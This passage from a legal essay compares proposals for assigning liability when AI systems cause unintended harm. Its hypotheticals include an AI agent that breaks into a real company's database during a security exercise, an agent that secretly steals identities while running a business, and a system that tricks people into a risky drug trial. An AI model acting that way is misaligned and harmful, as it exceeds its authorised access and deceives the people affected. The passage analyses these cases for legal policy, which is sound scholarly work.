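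The number of harmful outputs can differ from the number of people harmed. Ten thousand imitations of the presenter might have reached 10,000 listeners, or 200 listeners who heard 50 each. Van Keulen's order on the Claude records makes it possible to count users, since Anthropic could replace their names with pseudonyms as long as each one stayed linked to that user's prompts. Some users also won't be misled, like the editor who read ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters and knew it was false.

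The victim may never have used the system. If all 10,000 clips imitate the presenter, she has one substantial claim. If they imitate 10,000 different people, the error rate is the same, but each person's loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

### Getting hold of the system

All of this assumes that the expert can test the right version, which may no longer be available. Ten days before Saylor's ruling, Suno announced that it would retire all its existing models when new ones launched, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. GEMA had tested versions 3.5 and 4. Results from a newer model might be weak evidence about either, as Getty found with its watermarks. Safeguards also change, which is presumably why the claimants suing OpenAI wanted older chats. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce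 88 million logs from before it added a filter against copied text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

Courts can order companies to keep such evidence. Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) describes an order that covers 500 million randomly selected records, and any others from the period that contain certain search terms. Saved outputs can show what happened, but to rerun an exchange with a detail changed, a developer would also have to keep the model and the instructions, filters and search tools that surrounded it. The model on its own might behave quite differently from the product that people used.

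Outsiders who test a current product may also breach its terms of use. Many companies forbid customers to bypass safeguards or collect outputs automatically, and thorough sampling can require both. Some researchers have proposed a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith. This would help the presenter only if it covered people preparing a lawsuit, which companies are unlikely to offer.

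Outside researchers also lack logs of real use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few laboratories hold most of this data, and that public collections lean towards casual conversations. In a pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data with its own tool, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. This protects users' privacy, and a similar arrangement could give a court a rate of harmful output. But an opposing expert would want to check how the tool had classified individual conversations, and aggregate results don't allow that.

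An independent auditor with access to the records could do that checking. Anthropic has agreed to let METR do so for the break-ins by Anthropic's models. It also matters who commissions an audit, because Workday was able to withhold the bias tests that its lawyers had directed.

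## Which standard suits a harm that nobody chose?

Legal scholars have proposed several rules for deciding who pays when an AI system causes harm that no one intended. The rules are easiest to compare when each is applied to the same three cases.

- The presenter: employees of the recipe firm picked a default voice two years ago and kept no notes, and many listeners now take the voice for hers. David Greene has a similar complaint against Google.
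- The senator: a chatbot tells a user that a senator took a bribe. The story is false, and nobody has complained about it before.
- The break-in: a developer tells an AI agent to attack a fictional company as a security exercise, but leaves the agent connected to the internet by mistake. It gets into a real company's database, much as Claude models did in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed. It damages nothing, but the company spends $200,000 finding out what happened.

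### Presuming that software means what it does

Ayres and Balkin point out that courts already assign intentions without finding out what anyone wanted, as when tort law treats practical certainty of a result as intent. They would have courts also presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Their principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with a program. The people who design and run the program would owe reasonable care, even where a human defendant would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose. Where the law demands more than reasonable care from a person, such as a trustee, a company that used AI for the job would owe the same higher duty.

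This would be a big change for the senator, who would have to prove that the developer was careless but not that it acted with actual malice. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would not excuse a careless design. Users would mostly stay under the ordinary rules, but a user who prompted the chatbot for damaging material about her, true or not, and then published it would be treated as having acted with actual malice.

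The Supreme Court based the actual-malice requirement on the Constitution, so a state cannot simply replace it with negligence. Judges would first have to agree with Ayres and Balkin that the reasons for protecting human speakers don't apply to software.

In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) raises a more practical objection to relying on reasonable care. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability (B < P × L). The maker of an electric heater can estimate all three numbers. Lior argues that there is no agreement about any of them for AI, so negligence is the wrong measure for now.

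She may be too pessimistic about simple mistakes. If checking the test machine's connection would have cost $500, and a break-in costs a stranger $200,000, skipping the check was careless if the chance of a break-in was at least 1 in 400. A jury could decide that without knowing the exact chance. It would have much more trouble deciding which of several training methods a careful developer would have used to stop a chatbot from inventing bribes.

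Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, focus on the conduct of the AI system. They argue that legal intent has never been a simple report of what is in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and behaviour had looked serious. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

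- how much it does on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how opaque it is;
- whether it operates in a sensitive setting, such as healthcare or a service for children.

A court could treat the same conduct as intentional in a tort case and unintentional in a criminal one. Gervais and Nay tested the second factor. In fifty trials with accumulating failures, their agents never drifted from the goal, even when they gave up trying to reach it.

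Critics might say that this makes AI a legal person under another name. Gervais and Nay reply that a finding of intent in one area of law would not carry over to others, as legal personhood would. The company behind the system would still pay, and the system would gain no right to sue or own property. This answers the criticism well, but the factors also mix evidence of purpose with reasons for making a company pay. Persistence is evidence that a system is pursuing something, but opacity isn't, because a model doesn't act more deliberately when nobody can explain it. Gervais and Nay also suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against a company that can't explain its system, which seems a more honest use of opacity.

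Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use a system's behaviour to trace the fault of the people behind it. They treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight and its safety design for care. The safety design is good evidence about those people because they chose it. Goal pursuit may reveal less about them, since the agent in the break-in pursued a target that nobody had given it.

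*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that Weil helped design. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the victims would have to prove that the theft would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended the theft or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable.

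For torts that require a state of mind, the bill contains a rebuttable presumption. If a jury would infer that a person who behaved like the AI had the required state of mind, it would presume that the AI did too. Someone who invented a bribe would know the story was false, so the presumption would help the senator, if the Constitution allowed it. A developer would probably struggle to rebut the presumption, since experts disagree on whether AI systems have mental states.

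### Treating the AI as an employee

Other proposals borrow from employment law. Bathaee quotes the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone on a tavern servant who sells a customer bad wine. The customer could sue the servant's master, who never ordered that sale, because the master had given a general command to sell wine. Modern employers must pay even for deliberate wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work.

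Lior thinks courts can apply this rule to AI without rewriting tort law. An employer usually isn't liable for harm an employee causes while on business of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. An AI agent has no business of its own, so she argues that its principals should be liable for everything it does. She identifies the principals as the people or companies best able to influence the system, which is often the developer at first and may later be the company that uses it. If there are several principals, each would be liable for the whole loss.

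Like Herbosch, she would judge foreseeability by the general type of harm, so the developer need not have foreseen this particular break-in. She argues on practical grounds that developers could otherwise avoid liability for every such failure by pointing out that they had not expected its details.

Employer liability without an exception for frolics is close to strict liability, and Lior doesn't entirely resist this. She observes that courts have tended to be strict with new technologies and to ease off once people understood the risks. The larger difficulty is that an employer is liable only for a wrong that an employee has committed. If the wrong requires a state of mind, as libel of the senator does, someone must still have had it. Lior's approach would need Ayres and Balkin's presumption, or something like it, to meet that requirement.

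Bathaee applies employment law to only some systems. His sliding scale depends on whether anyone can see how the system reaches its decisions and on how closely people supervise it.

| | People can see how it decides | Nobody can see how it decides |
|---|---|---|
| People supervise it closely | The ordinary tests of intent apply | Relying on it without understanding it is evidence about the users' state of mind |
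| It runs largely by itself | The company must take reasonable care, as with an employee | The company bears the risk of what it does |

Suppose a bank uses an opaque model to value the homes that secure its loans, and staff check the results. If the staff ignored absurd valuations, investors who lost money could use that as evidence of recklessness. If the model ran unsupervised, the question would be whether the bank should have allowed that.

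Bathaee rejects strict liability as a general rule. He argues that developers who can't foresee what a system will do can't take precautions or buy the right amount of insurance, and that the threat of ruinous claims would keep small companies out of the market. Yet his own scheme imposes the broadest liability for opaque, unsupervised systems, whose behaviour is hardest to foresee. He would reserve the strictest treatment for dangerous settings, and he argues that the company chose to let such a system run by itself and could have chosen otherwise. But that argument from choice applies equally well to strict liability, since a developer under that rule could also supervise its system more closely or not release it.

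### Paying for the risk

Strict liability already applies to uncommon activities that are dangerous even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants a similar rule for the most advanced AI systems.

Weil's main economic argument concerns how much risky activity people undertake, as well as how careful they are. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow with AI companies, asking whether they used established safety methods but not whether they should have built the system at all.

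Suppose a company rents out an AI agent. Each job the agent does causes strangers $5 of harm on average, and a $1 safety check cuts that to $2. The check is worth buying under either rule. Under negligence, a company that has bought it owes nothing for the remaining $2, so it will accept any job that earns more than $1. Under strict liability, it also pays the $2, so it will accept only jobs that earn more than $3. A job that earns $2 leaves the company $1 better off and strangers $2 worse off, so refusing it is better overall.

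Customers can respond to a bad product by taking their business elsewhere. Weil argues that liability matters most for people like the presenter and the database owner, who never bought anything from the company and so lack that leverage.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence, with some changes, and emphasises benefits that a developer can't charge for. Suppose the $2 job also finds a flaw in software the public uses for free, and fixing it is worth $4 to them. The job now produces $6 of benefits for $3 of costs, including the remaining harm, but the company would still refuse it under strict liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments should reward such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, which they can aim more precisely than an exemption from paying for harm.

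Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence can cover the decision to do something at all, not only how it is done. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if a ground was too dangerous for cricket, "then it should not be played there at all". A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan thinks a jury could likewise find that a developer was careless to release a model. He seems right, but a jury could hardly decide whether the company should have run five million jobs last year instead of ten million, and Weil's argument still holds on that question.

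Strict liability has its own weakness when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion and a catastrophe that would cause $200 billion of damage and has a 2 per cent chance of happening without precautions. The first three columns below are his figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| Safety plan | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Plan plus developer's expected loss | Plan plus expected damage to everyone |
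|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

The comprehensive plan is by far the best for everyone. Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money will choose the basic one, because it can't lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, it can escape liability by being careful. If a court would accept the advanced plan as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than $60 million. If the court would accept only the comprehensive plan, the developer would choose the basic one again. Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence encourages both better plans, but his figures clearly support this only for the advanced plan.

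Weil would require developers to carry insurance and would raise damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that tricks 100 people into a risky drug trial, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If a jury decided that releasing the system had also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million.

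The break-in is arguably a near miss of this kind. But if the true chance were 0.02 per cent, the right award would be a tenth as large, and nobody can measure such chances that closely. The extra damages in Weil's example are also 200 times the compensation, and he acknowledges that American courts dislike such high multiples and generally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages.

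Legislators have received opposite proposals on liability for catastrophes. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, published a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield them from liability if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The Illinois bill covers events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. Both bills deal with far larger harms than those in the cases of the presenter, the senator and the hacked company.

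### Who would pay

The table assumes that the presenter's claim requires deliberate imitation and that she hasn't yet complained to the firm. For comparison, the last row applies an effect-based standard to all three cases.

| Approach | The presenter | The senator | The break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | The firm, if choosing a voice counts as designing an AI program and it was careless | The developer, if it was careless | The developer, which failed to check the connection |
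| Bathaee | Nobody, since people made the choice and could hear the voice | Probably the developer | The developer |
| Gervais and Nay | Probably nobody | Unclear, since the chatbot is opaque but was not pursuing a goal | The developer |
| Lior | The firm, if existing law covers accidental likeness | Probably nobody, without actual malice | The developer |
| Weil | Nobody, since a recipe app is not abnormally dangerous | The developer, under SB 358's presumption | The developer, however careful it was |
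| Effect-based standard | The firm, if listeners think she took part | The developer, if readers are likely to believe the story | The developer |

"Nobody" means that the injured person bears the loss.

All five proposals make the developer pay for the break-in. They were written for opaque systems that act with some independence, such as the agent. None clearly helps the presenter, because her problem is a missing developer record. People chose the voice, so there is no machine behaviour to attribute to anyone.

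The break-in is harder to judge than the table suggests because the company lost only money. Ramakrishnan discusses a model that repeatedly enters an outsider's database and does no lasting damage, while the owner spends heavily on protecting the database. Negligence law doesn't usually cover purely financial losses between strangers, and California's highest court has refused to apply an older tort, trespass to chattels, to electronic messages that did not harm the computers that received them. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges create a new duty for developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if people did them. Under any approach in the table, the company would need a legal change like this to recover its $200,000.

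### Objections to judging by effect

An effect-based standard is the only one in the table that reliably helps the presenter, but it has drawbacks. For example, companies might avoid actors who naturally sound like a star, a concern raised in the dispute over Sky.

How badly this would hurt such an actress depends on which effect counts. If it were enough for listeners to be reminded of the star, she could do little about it. If they had to believe that the star took part, a company could counter that belief by naming the actress on the opening screen. Net confusion in the invented survey of the recipe app was 14 points. If the credit reduced it to 4, a survey of the same size could no longer distinguish it from zero, and the actress would keep her job.

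Parody raises a similar problem. A test based on belief protects most jokes, but not all, as the "Mutant of Omaha" shirts showed. Ayres and Balkin would keep the ordinary rules for a person who uses an AI tool to make a joke, but the company that supplies the tool would still have to worry about listeners who missed the joke. The company might find it easiest to refuse every request for an impression. The objection is much stronger for a general voice generator than for the recipe app, because nobody loses a chance to speak if the app changes its narrator.

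A single large judgment threatens a small developer more than it threatens Google, and Bathaee's worry about barriers to entry applies to effect-based rules as well as to strict liability in general. Fault-based rules can hurt small companies too. The Future of Life Institute complains that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. Weil adds that strict liability is simpler to comply with because it has no required procedures that vary between states. A small firm would therefore need less legal advice, but it would still need insurance.

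Developers can often catch a harm without understanding its cause, as with the heating controller. This weakens the most basic complaint about judging by effect, that it is unfair to hold people liable for harm they could not prevent. Before launch, the recipe firm could have played its chosen voice to 30 strangers and asked whom it sounded like. If one listener in five would name the presenter, the chance that none of the 30 would is 0.8^30, or about 1 in 800. The test would have cost very little, and it would have worked even if nobody remembered why the firm liked the voice.

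A generator that makes a new voice for each recipe is harder to test, and some harm would get through any test. An effect-based standard with no defence would act as a charge on the product for the remaining harm. The argument for this charge is that the firm earns money from the generator and the presenter doesn't, but the firm may then have to pay for a resemblance that the best available precautions would not have prevented.

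### Rules that mix effect and fault

One compromise is to use effect to decide whether the conduct must stop and fault to decide who pays for past harm. Trademark law already partly follows this approach, since under *Romag* the defendant's state of mind weighs heavily when a court decides whether to award profits. If listeners were confused, the recipe firm would have to change the voice or add a clear credit, but it would owe damages only from when it should have known.

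Suppose the presenter lost $40,000 of work before her letter arrived and another $20,000 afterwards, while the firm ignored the letter. She would recover only the $20,000. The rule gives her a reason to complain early and the firm a reason to respond, and it spares a firm that made an honest mistake, but it leaves her $40,000 short. A court could reduce the shortfall by making the firm pay what hiring her would have cost, regardless of intent, and reserving other damages for firms at fault.

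This compromise suits ongoing harms. It does little for the company whose database the agent entered, because the money would be gone by the time a court could order the agent to stop. It only partly helps the senator, because American judges are wary of orders that forbid speech.

Another option is an effect-based standard with a justification defence, like the one in employment discrimination cases. That defence suits a hiring test, where the employer's legitimate need may conflict with the applicants' interests. It makes less sense for confusion, because a good reason for choosing a voice, such as its clarity, doesn't justify letting people think that the presenter approved the app. The defence would be fairer if the firm also had to show that no less harmful alternative would have met its need. A credit on the opening screen would usually be such an alternative.

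Ayres and Balkin propose a safe harbour for copyright. A developer that installed reasonable filters, kept them up to date and responded to requests from copyright owners could defend its copying as fair use, even if a few infringing outputs got through. A similar rule for voices might require a generator to compare each new voice with a list of famous ones. At one false match in 10,000 comparisons, a list of 5,000 names would wrongly flag about 39 per cent of innocent voices. A generator could easily make another voice, but the same rule would seriously harm human actors, who can't replace theirs.

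Ramakrishnan's compromise stays within negligence. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort for a person, or clearly violates what users or strangers can expect of it, he would let the injured person's case reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had taken reasonable care. Either version would help the owner of the database, who couldn't easily find an expert willing to testify against a frontier developer. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent specialists used to work for these companies or depend on them for access to models. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it had been careful, so it would have a reason to take care even when a disaster could bankrupt it.

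The rule would probably help the senator only if the chatbot repeated the story after a complaint, because a jury might see a first invention as an ordinary error, as it might under *res ipsa loquitur*. She would still have to prove actual malice, unless judges accepted Ayres and Balkin's argument. Ramakrishnan's rule would not help the presenter, because the recipe app did what its makers had set it up to do.
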